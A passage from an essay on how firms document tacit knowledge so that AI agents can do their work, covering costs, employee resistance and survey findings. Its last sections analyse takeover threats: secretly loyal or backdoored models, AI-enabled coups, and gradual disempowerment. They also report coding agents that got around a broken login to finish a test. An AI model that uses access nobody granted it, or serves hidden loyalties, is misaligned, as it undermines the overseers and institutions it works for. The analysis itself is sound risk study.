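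In *Why all this fuss about codified and tacit knowledge?* (2002), Johnson, Lorenz and Lundvall raised three objections to this economic account. They argued that it neglects the difference between knowing facts about the world and knowing how to do something. It also divides knowledge into what people can and cannot codify, although most useful knowledge is a mixture of the two and rarely survives codification intact. Finally, it assumes that codification is always progress.

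The firm's refund rule fits the first two objections, since it records when to ask Maria but not how she decides. Xerox illustrates the third. According to Kimble, Xerox's early knowledge management projects recorded how the company thought people should do their work and ignored what employees had learned in practice, which later proved vital.

These objections weaken the claim that firms could write down nearly everything if doing so were profitable. But they hardly apply to facts like the supplier's wrong tax code or the name of the person who may approve a late refund, and a large firm has thousands of such facts.

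### Which knowledge people can put into words

The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, separates relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge. The examples below are from the invented medical supplies firm:

| Kind | Why it is tacit | Example | Can someone write it down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational | Someone keeps it secret, or doesn't realize that others need it. | Hospitals get more time to claim a refund. | Yes, a bit at a time. |
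| Somatic | It is a skill of the body. | A packer can feel that a rubber glove has begun to perish. | In principle, though reading the description won't give anyone the skill. |
| Collective | People acquire it by belonging to a group. | An account manager knows how firmly to refuse a hospital without giving offence. | Not "as far as we can foresee". |

Relational knowledge can seem harder to write down than it is. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, describe scientists who tried to copy a new type of laser from its circuit diagram. They put a capacitor the size of a car battery on the bench, which was the natural place for it, and the laser didn't work. People in contact with a successful laboratory tended to copy its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down above the laser. This kept one of the wires short, which was essential, but they could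 copy the habit without knowing the reason for it. The reason later became widely understood and was added to the written instructions.

Collins points out that all three kinds feel the same to someone who lacks them, because in each case the newcomer has to spend time with people who have the knowledge. The kinds also tend to occur together. For example, machines can take over much of a master baker's work, but judging how imperfect a loaf can be and still be acceptable takes collective knowledge. So if a clerk has trouble explaining a job, a firm can't conclude that nobody could ever write it down.

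Collins and Thorne illustrate collective knowledge with a group of gravitational-wave physicists who received a paper attacking their field's methods. A physics professor had written it, and one of the group called it professionally done. They still chose not to study it, partly because of its style, its unfamiliar journal and a line of argument their field considered exhausted. Physicists learn to judge papers this way largely by talking to one another in small groups, and Collins and Thorne argue that language models have no access to those conversations.

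Firms can partly change that access. A company that transcribes its meetings and works in shared channels gives a model much of the talk that a new employee would overhear. Collins and Thorne accept that models might learn from speech, but think they would need structured exposure similar to an apprenticeship, because unfiltered talk would teach them nonsense along with expertise. They also say that language models are incapable of original thought. AI systems' mathematical results in 2026 have made that claim outdated, so Collins and Thorne's view of what models can learn may also prove too pessimistic.

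Collins's division concerns what people can put into words, not what a machine can learn. An apprentice picks up collective knowledge without being told it, and a model trained on enough examples may do the same. Knowledge that nobody can codify is a lasting barrier only for systems that have to rely on written instructions.

### A simple model of when writing pays

Suppose a process runs *n* times a year. A written version covers a share *p* of the cases and saves *b* dollars each time it applies. Writing it costs *C*, and keeping it up to date costs *m* a year. If the firm expects to use it for *T* years, codification pays when

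T(npb − m) > C

As an illustration, let *p* be 0.7, *b* be $4 and *m* be $1,500:

| Cases a year | Cost of writing | Yearly saving after upkeep | Time to recover the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $10,000, written by employees | $4,100 | 2.4 years |
| 2,000 | $3,000, drafted by agents | $4,100 | 0.7 years |
| 20 | Either | −$1,444 | Never |

Cheaper drafting shortens the wait but doesn't reduce upkeep. With these figures, a process needs about 536 cases a year to cover its upkeep, even if the first draft is free. If agents also maintained the document and cut upkeep to $150, the threshold would fall to 54 cases. Agents that repair outdated documents, like the one OpenAI's team uses, may therefore help uncommon processes more than agents that only write the first draft.

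Agents may also raise *b*, because a skill file may let an agent handle the whole case, whereas a handbook saves a clerk a few minutes of asking around. If *b* rose to $8, the firm would recover even the $10,000 in about a year.

Frequent change has the opposite effect. If the firm replaces its refund policy every two years, the $3,000 version earns back its cost but the $10,000 version doesn't. Kimble reports that the economists Patrick Cohendet and Edward Steinmueller expect increasing returns from codifying stable matters, such as a physical process, but not from codifying skills that depend on shifting relationships between people.

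The formula leaves out the cost of applying a documented procedure to cases it doesn't fit. If the agent wrongly applies the procedure to 1% of the 2,000 cases and each mistake costs $100, the yearly saving falls from $4,100 to $2,100. An error rate of just over 2% would eliminate the saving.

If firms reason roughly like this, they will document frequent routines for agents first and rare procedures, including many emergency procedures, last. The firm's cold store may fail on a holiday weekend once in five years, and the staff who dealt with the last failure may have left. Each emergency also differs from the one before, which lowers *p*, and the firm gets few chances to test what it wrote.

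But a written plan can save a great deal in an emergency. If it covers 70% of cold store failures and saves $50,000 when it applies, it is worth an average of $7,000 a year, well above the cost of upkeep. Airlines write emergency checklists for the same reason. Cowan and colleagues' rule concerns perceived costs and benefits, so a small firm may still not write a plan, because it sees the cost immediately and the benefit only after something fails.

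Those perceptions also vary within a firm. The company gains if Maria explains how she decides, but she gives up time and perhaps some job security, which professionals in the study by Song and colleagues worried about. A document that would benefit the firm can go unwritten because the person who would have to write it gains nothing.

### Changing the work to suit the machine

A firm can arrange its work so that nobody needs a piece of undocumented knowledge, instead of recording it. The economist David Autor calls this "environmental control", in which engineers simplify a machine's surroundings enough for it to work in them. Cars can't cross most natural ground, so people paved roads for them. When Autor was writing in 2014, robots could install windshields on an assembly line, where the work is predictable, but repair shops still used technicians to replace broken ones.

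Autor also gave the example of Amazon's warehouses, where robots carried entire shelves across a level floor to employees, who picked out the goods. The robots didn't have to recognize or grip items, so nobody had to work out how to describe those skills to a machine.

The refund form is a small example of this. Once customers have to enter the order number, the firm no longer needs a clerk who can work out which order an email refers to, so it never has to write that skill down. Collins and Thorne distinguish a salute, which a person can perform by repeating the same movement, from a greeting, which has to vary with the social setting. Handling refund emails is somewhat like greeting someone, while processing a form is more like saluting, because it can be done the same way each time.

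Many firms have already changed their processes in this way to fit packaged enterprise software, which handles accounts, orders, stock and payroll in one system. Each package was built on assumptions about how a business runs. Buyers could pay programmers to alter the software, but this was expensive and made later upgrades harder, so firms often changed their own procedures instead. They dropped many local habits without documenting them, while some employees kept private spreadsheets for whatever the new system couldn't handle.

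The harm from simplification can take a long time to appear. In an essay in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, Scott writes that Germany's single-species forests gave steady yields at low cost for nearly a century before they exhausted the soil. A firm that judged such a project after five years would have called it a success. Scott regards large companies as simplifiers on the same scale as states, except that "for capitalists, simplification must pay". That condition gives little protection if the harm appears after the period managers look at.

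People also adapt to whatever an institution counts. Scott recounts that France once taxed houses by their number of doors and windows, so peasants built homes with as few openings as possible, which harmed their health for generations. Customers of the medical supplies firm may learn which reason on the refund form gets the quickest payment and choose it whether or not it is true.

Agents can work in less controlled environments than earlier machines needed. Insight Partners' *The jagged frontier of generative AI* (2026), a write-up of a talk by Mollick, reports that some large organizations are experimenting with agents that operate old software through the same screens people use. The agents extract and combine data without a formal migration. This is slow and imperfect, but the company doesn't have to rebuild the old system first.

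### Training agents on results

In the One Useful Thing essay that retells Huising's study, Mollick suggests that firms may not have to sort out their processes. The idea comes from the "bitter lesson", a term the computer scientist Richard Sutton introduced in 2019. AI researchers had repeatedly built human expertise into their programs, and general methods with more computing power had then overtaken them. Chess programmers spent decades encoding rules about openings and king safety. Deep Blue, which beat the world's best player, combined some of that knowledge with a search of 200 million positions a second. AlphaZero later started with no chess strategy, learned by playing against itself, and surpassed human players.

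Mollick compares two agents, Manus and ChatGPT agent. Manus's makers wrote hundreds of lines of instructions on how it should work, including how to make a to-do list. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent by rating results, such as the quality of a finished Excel file, without prescribing a method. When Mollick asked both for a graph of chess ratings over time, ChatGPT agent found more credible sources and produced a working spreadsheet, while Manus's spreadsheet had errors. Mollick didn't claim to know from this one task which agent was better overall, but expected the one trained on results to improve faster.

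If this approach works for organizations, a company could define a good sales report or a well-handled complaint and let agents find their own way through its messy, undocumented processes. Mollick leaves open whether this will happen, and it probably depends on the kind of work.

Chess suits the method unusually well because the rules determine who won and a program can lose millions of games at no cost beyond the computing. Some office work suits it almost as well. For example, a program can check on the same day whether a credit matches the returned goods, so an agent could practise that task many times on old cases.

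Whether the firm treats its hospitals well is much harder to measure. One measure is contract renewals, but they come late and have many causes. Suppose the firm has 40 hospital customers whose contracts come up for renewal every three years, or about 13 renewal decisions a year. If generous refunds raised the renewal rate from 80% to 90%, the firm would need roughly 400 decisions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which would take about 30 years. Staff may also disagree about what counts as success, since the finance department focuses on the cost of refunds and Maria on the customers she kept. The firm also can't let an agent learn by trial and error, because its mistakes would offend hospitals.

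AI developers could avoid some of these problems by training agents in simulated companies, where mistakes are harmless and results arrive quickly. There, an agent might learn how to look for information, when to ask a colleague and how to handle an angry customer. However good this training is, the agent won't know facts specific to the firm that uses it, such as the date from which the firm counts overdue days. Training on results may replace a map of the process, but the agent would still have to look up such facts or ask someone.

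Someone also has to decide what a good result is, which can take the same collective knowledge that a baker uses to judge a loaf. But people can rate examples without explaining their standards. A manager who can't say what makes a report good may still reliably choose the better of two, and a model can learn from many such choices. Developers can therefore use some tacit judgment without codifying it, though the people who have that judgment must spend time rating examples.

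In some work, the process matters as well as the result. In the talk reported by Insight Partners, Mollick said that businesses whose value lies in an output are in trouble, but he was more hopeful about those where the conversations behind a report matter more than the report. A consultant to non-profits wrote in a comment on the One Useful Thing essay that a meeting may strengthen a team even if it produces nothing. The law can also require particular steps, such as a bank's checks on its customers.

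### Why some knowledge will stay undocumented

Written rules work because people know how to apply them and when to depart from them. Work-to-rule strikes, in which employees do only what the rules require, show this. When Paris taxi drivers used the tactic and all obeyed the entire traffic code at once, traffic came to a halt. *high modernism and expert knowledge* (2010) quotes Scott's general conclusion about "the indispensable role of practical knowledge, informal processes, and improvisation".

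*The Void at the Heart of Rules* (Reynaud, 2005) examined the same dependence in a Paris Metro workshop where management had introduced a productivity bonus in 1992. In Reynaud's account, rules are incomplete when people come to apply them, and workplace routines help manage what the rules leave open.

Adding more rules doesn't fully solve the problem. Kimble, drawing on Paul Duguid, explains that if readers need a codebook to understand a document, they may need another to understand the codebook, and so on without end. The medical supplies firm could extend its refund exception to hospices and then define "hospice", but somebody would still have to judge whether a particular customer fits the definition.

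Jessitron's blog post *Work to Rule* (2014) calls every computer program a perfect example of working to rule, because a computer does exactly what its instructions state. This is less true of language models than of the programs of 2014. People don't need every term in an instruction defined because they rely on shared understanding, and models have acquired a good deal of that understanding from human text.

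Still, an agent's general understanding can differ from the firm's, and agents sometimes follow a written rule that a colleague would know to ignore, as they did with the outdated folder name in the experiment by Mehtiyev and colleagues. Firms that replace experienced employees with agents may therefore discover faulty rules that those employees had been quietly correcting.

New undocumented knowledge also keeps arriving. Collins and Thorne argue that people can make existing relational knowledge explicit, but that an advancing science will always produce more. The same happens in companies, where employees find workarounds for a new product, supplier or regulation before anyone writes instructions. Avini and Trez complain that fixed playbooks go out of date as soon as the business changes faster than the document.

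An example with invented numbers shows how this limits codification. Suppose employees develop 100 new undocumented practices a year, and the firm records a quarter of its backlog each year. The backlog will settle at 400, where the firm records as many practices each year as it gains. If agents help it record half the backlog each year, the backlog will settle at 200. Better tools make the barrier smaller, but it disappears only if the firm stops changing or records each practice as soon as it appears. The knowledge that remains undocumented will tend to be the newest, or too rare or hard to describe to be worth recording.

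A redesign adds to the backlog, partly because employees have to learn how to manage the agents. Their experience with human teams may mislead them. Liu compared seven ways of organizing agents on 8,000 simulated tasks and also examined runs with real models. Arrangements that imitated human organizations often did worse when they added handoffs that lost information, discussions among agents prone to the same errors, or extra checking. Arrangements that kept information in a shared, inspectable record did better. Managers used to asking for a second opinion have to learn that a second agent's agreement may mean very little, since both agents may be prone to the same errors.

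Research like Liu's turns some of this experience into advice that other firms can use. But a supervisor also learns things about one agent, such as which of its refund queries are usually trivial and which mean that a customer is about to leave. If the firm replaces the underlying model every few months, those lessons may go out of date before they save it as much as it spent writing them down.

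## How far have organizations adapted, and what slows them?

Peck (2026) reports in *AI's anti-change agents* that businesses are spending billions of dollars to give employees AI tools, but executives say most companies have not worked out what to do next. Recording exceptions, connecting systems and rearranging jobs take longer than buying licences, and they need the cooperation of the people whose work will change.

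Surveys suggest that few organizations have rebuilt whole processes around agents. In Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, 57% of organizations used agents for multi-stage work, but only 16% used them for processes that cross departments. One team can set up an agent that collects figures and drafts its weekly report without asking anyone else, but a refund that passes through sales, the warehouse and finance needs all three departments to agree on the rules.

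DeMent (2026), in *AI productivity starts with redesigning the work*, cites research on the back offices of large companies in which fewer than one in five organizations had automated most of their processes. These offices might be expected to be furthest ahead, since they repeat the same few processes thousands of times. Ordinary software can automate a process too, so the share that has redesigned most processes for agents is probably lower. In Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report*, roughly one in five workers were skilled at using AI and had an employer whose rules and management supported it. About one in ten had the skill but worked for a company that wasn't ready.

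None of these sources is neutral. Anthropic and Microsoft sell AI, and DeMent's firm, which advises companies on process design, benefits if they feel unprepared. But their figures all suggest that agents are fairly common within one team's work and rare in processes that run through a whole company.

The amount of AI a firm uses is a poor measure of how far it has adapted. Tokens per employee are easy to count, and some firms urge staff to use as many as they can. 虎嗅网's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, calls this habit "tokenmaxxing". Suppose agents at two firms handle the same refund. At the first, the agent reads a 500-token rule. At the second, nobody has written the rule down, so the agent searches 40,000 tokens of old chat messages and may still guess wrong. The second firm appears to use AI 80 times as heavily because its process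 is harder for an agent to read. A more useful measure, though it takes more work to collect, would be how many cases an agent finishes correctly without a person having to supply a missing fact.

In September 2025, Anthropic published an analysis of traffic from businesses and developers that connect Claude to their own software. They used Claude heavily for coding. Both coding and office administration were more common uses among them than among people on Claude's chat site. Anthropic concluded that a lack of accessible context was limiting more complex uses, and that some firms might need to reorganize their data before adopting them.

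### What Anthropic's customers said

Anthropic's *Working with AI*, published in November 2026, is based on 66 interviews at 58 US companies. The companies ranged from new AI startups to century-old firms, and included manufacturers, hedge funds and trucking companies. Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, notes that the researchers chose them for variety and did not try to represent the whole economy. All the companies were Anthropic customers, and most of the estimates of value came from the interviewees themselves.

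Among the nearly 300 uses of AI covered in an interview study, those that had required the most organizational change also brought the most value, according to AI Founders' *AI se vyplatila tam, kde firmy přestavěly organizaci* (2026), a Czech summary of the study. For these uses, firms had created new roles, rebuilt their approval procedures, or reorganized a whole department around the AI model. Tools that fitted into the existing workday, such as help with presentations, were easy to introduce but also easy to forget. An operations director in hospitality said that individual employees have no authority to change how work gets done.

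Reorganization may explain only part of its link with value. Firms are more likely to reorganize around a use that already looks promising, and a manager who has pushed through a painful reorganization may be reluctant to call it a waste. But some of the cases show how reorganizing could help. At one construction company, a project manager used to phone every site each morning, collect progress reports and write a daily summary for clients. An agent now does this, and the manager spends the time discussing the project's bigger problems with clients. Other companies merged product management, design, programming and testing into one job, so that one person takes a product from start to finish and the firm depends less on unwritten agreements between departments.

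For some of the uses, interviewees said whether there had been a gain and who had received it. Combining the figures in the Chinese and Czech articles gives this breakdown:

| Result | Share of uses |
|---|---|
| Higher output, including better quality and new products | 55% |
| Lower costs | 19% |
| Direct benefit to employees | 7% |
| No business value yet | about 19% |

Of the AI uses that raised output, roughly half sped up or extended work the company already did, and the rest improved products or created new ones. Employees benefited mostly by being relieved of tedious work. Only 1% of the uses gave them more time off.

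### More output than people can check

According to AI Founders, the news site The Decoder counted the obstacles in one of Anthropic's charts. The most common was having too much AI output to review, with 49 mentions, followed by resistance from staff with 43 and the need for expert checks and testing with 42. Skeptical customers had 13 mentions and regulation only 4. These counts measure how often each problem was mentioned, not how serious it was.

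Missing documentation may cause some of the reviewing, though it is not among these five obstacles. Reviewers often supply information the agent lacked, and they do so separately for each document. At one company, the chief investment officer found that AI-generated financial forecasts rested on outdated assumptions. The officer might have had less to correct if someone had kept the current assumptions where the AI could read them.

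Of the 19% of uses without business value, about 5 percentage points were cases where review had used up the time saved. AI Founders argues that better models will lengthen the review queue because they produce more, but that is true only if people keep checking everything. If a document takes ten minutes to check, checking 1,000 documents takes about 167 hours, while checking a random 5% of them takes a little over eight. A firm can switch to sampling once errors are rare and minor enough, which may work for meeting notes but not for court filings. Many firms can't yet judge when they have reached that point, and neither can the Anthropic staff whom Wilmers and colleagues studied.

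Other parts of a business can also fail to keep up. An equipment manufacturer found that AI could easily translate its product's interface into ten languages, but dropped the idea because it had no support staff who spoke them.

### When employees refuse

A technically successful agent may still fail because of how it redistributes work. *AI系統做得出來卻推不動，Anthropic 訪58家企業揭自動化卡關原因* (2026), an article in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, describes a developer at a law firm who took less than a week to build an agent that checks for conflicts of interest, such as a new client who is suing an existing one. Lawyers could request a check in ordinary language, and the agent ran the right software. But the new process moved complicated cases from the lawyers to the staff who handle conflict checks. Those staff objected, and the firm shelved the agent and returned to its old procedure.

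At another company, an agent compared applications with company policy and passed its analysis to human reviewers. Management wanted each reviewer to handle twice as many cases and planned to cut the following year's new reviewer positions by more than 90%. The reviewers resisted. One manager wondered how to motivate people to do twice the work, even if they could, and the company considered offering gift cards.

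Reviewers had little reason to double their workload for a gift card. The plan would have cut only future positions, but doubling their output would also have shown that the company could manage with fewer reviewers. More documentation would not have solved either problem, because the staff understood the new procedures and didn't want them.

### Why employees keep what they know to themselves

*Hivemind* (Sundaresan, 2026), which proposes software for sharing knowledge between employees' AI agents, summarizes research on knowledge hiding, the deliberate concealment of knowledge from colleagues. Studies have found it to be widespread and have linked it to competition, a feeling of owning the knowledge, and hostility or abuse at work. But Sundaresan thinks that knowledge usually goes unshared because employees are busy, nobody prompts them to share, and they don't know who would benefit. Departments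 may also use different words for the same thing, so a search can miss an answer that someone did record.

Some employees hide how they use AI or how much time it saves them. Two partners at a law firm called in a paralegal, Mark, to discuss his use of AI. He expected to lose his job, but his AI-drafted letters were better than his colleagues', and the partners wanted to know how he wrote his prompts. Mark told interviewers that he didn't want to share his method with anyone. At another company, an executive found that employees would not disclose that AI saved them ten hours a week, because they wanted to spend the time walking their dogs.

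Inadequate official systems, as well as fear of losing an advantage, can lead people to hide how much AI helps them. In Glean's *AI Index*, a survey by a company that sells AI search tools, 36% of the people who reported gains in both productivity and quality from AI hid how much it helped. Glean says they are often working around an official system that is too slow or too narrow, and 54% used unapproved tools or broke the rules for approved ones. A firm could win some of these people over just by providing better tools.

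Experts have more to lose from AI agents, but companies often need their help to build the agents that would do their work. The experts write the prompts, design the workflow and judge the results. One employee told Anthropic's interviewers that cooperating with such a project would be like building their own coffin.

An expert might refuse to share knowledge even when sharing would benefit the company more than it costs the expert. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Maria's unwritten judgment about hospitals would be worth $20,000 to the medical supplies firm if she documented it. Doing so would raise her chance of losing her job by ten percentage points, and losing it would cost her $60,000 in pay before she found similar work. Her expected loss is $6,000, so both would gain if the firm paid her $10,000 to write everything down. If the firm instead asked her to do it as part of her job,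 she would bear that loss and have a reason to refuse. The cost model for codification left out the expert's loss.

Such a deal is hard to make. The firm can't credibly promise to keep Maria for years, and it can't tell whether she has left out something important unless a manager already knows most of what she knows.

### The employer's case, and ways to reward sharing

Employers have good reasons to ask employees to share this knowledge. Employees usually gain it during paid hours. If it stays with one person, the firm comes to depend on them, colleagues solve the same problems again, and new hires take longer to train. Secrecy can also hide bad work. Some of the application reviewers finished a case in two minutes, while others took more than ten. The fast ones may have found a better method or may be skipping checks, and the company can't know which without looking at how they work.

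Monitoring employees too closely may discourage them from sharing knowledge. Some supervisors now begin the day with AI-generated reports on each employee's workload and errors, and can ask about a drop in a particular hour. One engineering executive said that employees now have to make their work understandable to their boss's AI agent as well as to their boss. Sundaresan cites a study of military officers in which close monitoring reduced knowledge sharing by damaging relationships with supervisors. In a 2026 study, however, monitoring intended to help employees develop was associated with more sharing, while monitoring intended to deter them had no significant effect. Employees may therefore react to what they think the records are for.

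Five of the companies in Anthropic's study had dismissed employees for refusing to adopt AI. The threat of dismissal can make people use a tool, but it gives them no reason to share what they know. Only two companies had eliminated jobs because of automation, but two thirds had reduced hiring, so employees could reasonably worry that job cuts would follow.

A firm can make sharing worthwhile by ensuring that employees benefit from it. The construction manager lost a tedious task and got more interesting work. A firm could also let employees who want shorter hours keep part of the time they save, which might persuade the dog owners to reveal their ten hours. Another law firm has junior and senior lawyers review AI drafts together, so juniors still learn to judge documents they no longer write from scratch. This also gives seniors a reason to explain their corrections, and the firm could record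 those explanations for its agents.

Sundaresan proposes letting employees control what they share. Each person's AI assistant would keep its own memory of their work, other people's agents could query it only with permission, and answers would credit the source. Some earlier research found people more willing to contribute on such terms. But Sundaresan has built only a prototype and has not measured whether it helps a company. The design would also make the firm dependent on individuals, since a colleague's knowledge would be unavailable when their device is offline and might go with them when they leave.

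### Old systems and new tools to maintain

Old or scattered systems can slow even willing employees. An accountant used AI to write a program that checks whether employers' contributions to 401(k) plans, a type of US retirement account, reached the right investment funds. The check took up to 80 hours by hand because it meant comparing records from dozens of systems and service providers. Colleagues praised the prototype, but the company still needed an outside contractor to build the production version, which wasn't in use months later. 自由時報 doesn't explain the delay. In general, though, a production system needs dependable access to every source, not just the records the prototype's author gathered.

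DeMent cites research in which older technology was the leading barrier to transformation. In Anthropic's survey of organizations, 46% named integration as a challenge, 42% named data quality, and 39% named managing change. Some obstacles come from outside the firm, for example when platforms such as Slack restrict other vendors' agents.

A firm can start automating before it has repaired everything. DeMent describes a technology company that traced many problems in paying suppliers back to its purchase orders. It improved the purchase orders before automating the payments, and afterwards about 70% of orders needed no action from a buyer. DeMent credits a manager who had authority over the whole process, and says that many firms make people responsible for a process without giving them the power to change it. This is a consultant's account of an unnamed company, and it doesn't say what the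 percentage was before the changes.

New tools need maintenance. The operations director of a large law firm considered using AI to build a recruiting dashboard but decided against it because somebody would have had to maintain it. Commercial products cost $30 to $100 a month, so if maintenance cost $60 an hour, two hours a month would cost more than the most expensive subscription. Another team replaced a $10,000-a-year product with a tool it had built itself. At the same hourly rate, that saving would pay for about 167 hours of maintenance a year.

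Tools that employees build can also create new undocumented knowledge. Of about 100 AI-built programs that Anthropic's researchers could classify, 80% automated tasks that people had done by hand. A quality inspector at a chemical plant, who had no programming experience, built one that monitors filtration rates. A program like this captures part of what its author knows about the job, but if the author leaves, nobody at the company may know why it works as it does or when to distrust it.

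Some tools also go unused. One law firm's management commissioned automations that hardly any of the intended users opened, which the report calls "zombie" applications. MIT Sloan's *Stop debating automation vs. augmentation* advises firms to redesign a small number of valuable workflows because each one requires substantial investment. If firms follow this advice, agents will be unable to interpret much of their other work for some time.

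### Which organizations are ready for agents, and how fast others are catching up

Software teams have adapted furthest, because their work is already in text and automated tests can catch many mistakes. Agents are also becoming able to handle frequent transactions within one department when a program can check the result, as with ordinary refunds and purchase orders. Young companies have an advantage in both areas because they have fewer old systems and can record decisions from the start. Agents are still much less able to handle processes that cross departments, rare procedures, and work whose quality only an experienced person can judge. Most large, older organizations have all these kinds of work, so an agent may be able to handle a company's invoices but not its disputes with suppliers.

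Firms can do the technical work within months, as Sierra and Yahoo did for some of their processes. Getting people to rely on the result can take much longer. Most of Yahoo's engineers had not installed its skills, and the law firm's conflict-checking agent, built in less than a week, never replaced the old procedure. Better models will shorten the technical work further, but people will still have to agree on which department gives up authority and what experts receive for sharing their knowledge. Processes that depend on such agreements seem likely to take several years to change, though a firm under heavy pressure may move faster.

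New firms could also overtake old ones before the old ones adapt. Six AI startups in Anthropic's study estimated that without AI they would need, on average, four times as many employees. If the true figure is even half that, such firms could take customers from competitors that never documented their processes. This is more likely in software or marketing than in banking, where a new firm needs a licence, or in public administration, where citizens usually can't choose another provider.

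## Does adaptation make an institution easier to take over?

The law firm in Anthropic's study shelved its conflict-checking agent because the staff who handle those checks objected. Employees can often block a change they dislike, since managers depend on them to do the work and to explain how it is done. Someone who took over an organization illegitimately would depend on them too. If agents can do the work from written procedures, both legitimate managers and someone who seized control need the staff less.

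The argument that this makes capture easier has four steps:

1. An institution's staff know things that any new controller needs in order to run it.
2. They can therefore obstruct a controller they reject, by leaving, refusing to work or following the rules to the letter. This gives them a practical veto.
3. Written procedures, and agents that carry them out, let a controller manage without most of these people.
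4. Whoever directs the agents, or the agents themselves, can then run the institution with fewer people's consent.

Suppose a finance director at the medical supplies firm wants to divert company money. The scheme needs 20 employees to go along with it, and each has a 10% chance of refusing or reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 comply is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If agents do the work of 17 of them, the chance that the other three comply is 0.9³, or about 73%.

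The gap may be smaller with real employees, because they may find it easier to comply once a few of their colleagues have. Agents may also refuse, because developers train models to decline some harmful requests. But 17 agents running on the same model with the same instructions will probably all make the same choice, so together they offer closer to one chance of refusal than 17.

Weakening the staff's veto makes an institution easier to govern as well as easier to take over, because staff can also use the veto against people who have the right to direct them. For example, officials may stall a new minister's policy even though voters chose it.

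Adaptation might help four kinds of actors take over an institution: a rival that copies its processes, a supplier whose models it depends on, a small group inside or above it, and an AI system pursuing its own aims.

### Rivals and suppliers

A rival that obtains a firm's written procedures can compete with the firm more easily but gains no control over it. Copying the firm is also harder than it sounds. In *Knowledge and the Speed of the Transfer and Imitation of Organizational Capabilities* (1995), Udo Zander and Bruce Kogut studied how fast manufacturing capabilities spread and how fast others imitate them. They describe firms as social communities whose members share ways of coding what they know, which helps colleagues pass on new skills. They argue that new knowledge is difficult to reproduce without such a community.

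If they are right, codification should help a firm's own branches more than its competitors. A rival with a copy of the refund skill would learn that the hospital accounts manager may approve up to $5,000, but it would not have Maria, her contracts or her years of dealing with those hospitals. Multinational companies are more likely to keep a manufacturing technology within subsidiaries they own when it is hard to write down and teach, which also suggests that codified knowledge is easier to transfer.

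Agents weaken this protection, because a rival's agent could run a copied skill even if nobody at the rival fully understood it. That may be enough for routine work such as matching invoices to orders. Zander and Kogut also warn that because codification helps firms compete, they adopt ways of organizing that don't suit every competitive environment. A firm that standardizes for speed may therefore be at greater risk from a change in its market than from an imitator.

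A model supplier has more direct leverage, because the firm's work stops if the model stops working. The supplier can raise prices, withdraw a model or change how the model behaves. Suppose the medical supplies firm would have to spend $100,000 to test all its procedures on another company's model. Its current supplier could charge almost that much extra in total before switching would save the firm money.

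Codification can also reduce this dependence. Skill files and MCP servers use open standards, so a firm can move them to another supplier's agents. But it may have to leave behind whatever the old supplier's system learned about the firm and stored in its own format.

Suppliers that abuse their position may also lose it. The venture capital firm Amplify Partners draws a similar lesson from Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's work on international finance. Dollar clearing and the SWIFT payment-messaging system let the US government see the world's transactions and cut off banks or whole countries. It used this power so freely that other countries began to build their own payment systems. But that took years, and a firm whose agents stopped working tomorrow would need a replacement much sooner.

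A supplier would come closer to capturing a customer by training a hidden preference into its model than by overcharging. The model might, for example, recommend the supplier's business partners whenever an agent chose a vendor. The customer would still own its procedures and approve the purchases, but the supplier would be steering its decisions.

### A small group that needs fewer followers

People who seize a state have usually needed many others to cooperate. Soldiers have to obey them, and officials have to keep paying salaries and pensions. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that sufficiently capable AI could replace much of this cooperation. They describe three dangers:

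- **Loyalty to one leader.** A head of state or of a company could deploy AI systems that obey that person, in place of people who might refuse an illegal order.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone at an AI developer could train systems to serve them covertly. Governments might then adopt those systems without knowing whom they serve.
- **Exclusive access.** A small group could keep the most capable systems for itself and use them for planning or cyberattacks that nobody else could match.

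Documented processes matter most when a leader wants to run an institution with loyal AI agents. In a pensions office, for example, the leader would have to tell the agents how the office decides claims, and could reuse any instructions it had already written for its own agents. A secretly loyal system could exploit permissions that the office had already granted it. A group with exclusive access to far better AI would depend much less on the target's documentation, because it might be able to reconstruct undocumented procedures from old records.

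The same mechanism could work inside a company. A firm that removes its middle managers, as Block plans to, has fewer people who could question an improper order before passing it on. But a company's leaders still answer to courts and shareholders. Even in a state, a group planning a coup would still need soldiers, police or machines capable of physical force, because agents that can run a pensions office can't arrest a judge.

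An AI system with its own aims might benefit from a human coup. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups* points out that the plotters would have to trust AI systems to seize power for them and could not easily use people to keep those systems in check. If the systems' aims differed from the plotters', the plotters would have removed the people best placed to stop the systems.

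Such a system could also begin with ordinary office access. It would have a written account of how the institution works, permission to act in several departments and perhaps other copies of itself working alongside it. At Sierra, coding agents got around a broken login while trying to finish an assigned test, which shows that agents sometimes use access nobody meant to give them. It is not evidence that they were trying to take control of the company.

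### Losing control without a seizure

People can also lose control of an institution without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that this could happen to whole societies, even if AI improves only in small steps and AI systems make no coordinated attempt to gain power.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and states serve people because people influence them. People do this openly, by voting or choosing what to buy, but they also have influence because these systems need human labour and thought to function. Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate this second kind of influence because no one has seen a society without it.

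A government that depends on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to educate them and keep their cooperation. *Rentier states*, which depend more on income such as oil revenue, need their citizens less and can be less responsive to them. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar of states funded mainly by taxes on AI profits. They add that soldiers can refuse orders and that officials use discretion when they apply the law. An institution's staff have the same influence on a smaller scale through their practical veto.

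In their account, competition pushes institutions to give this up. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't, and states face similar pressure from other states. The results may look good at first, with less corruption, lower crime and better public services. Elections continue, but politicians increasingly rely on AI systems to write legislation and to tell them what the law is. Losses in one area also make it harder to resist losses in others. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend those profits on influencing policy.

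The medical supplies firm could go through a minor version of this. Its agent handles refunds well, so the firm raises the agent's limit from $500 to $2,000. Later the firm lets another agent propose the limits and stops replacing clerks who leave. A manager approves each change. After ten years nobody can run the refunds desk by hand, and the managers can't switch off the agents without stopping refunds.

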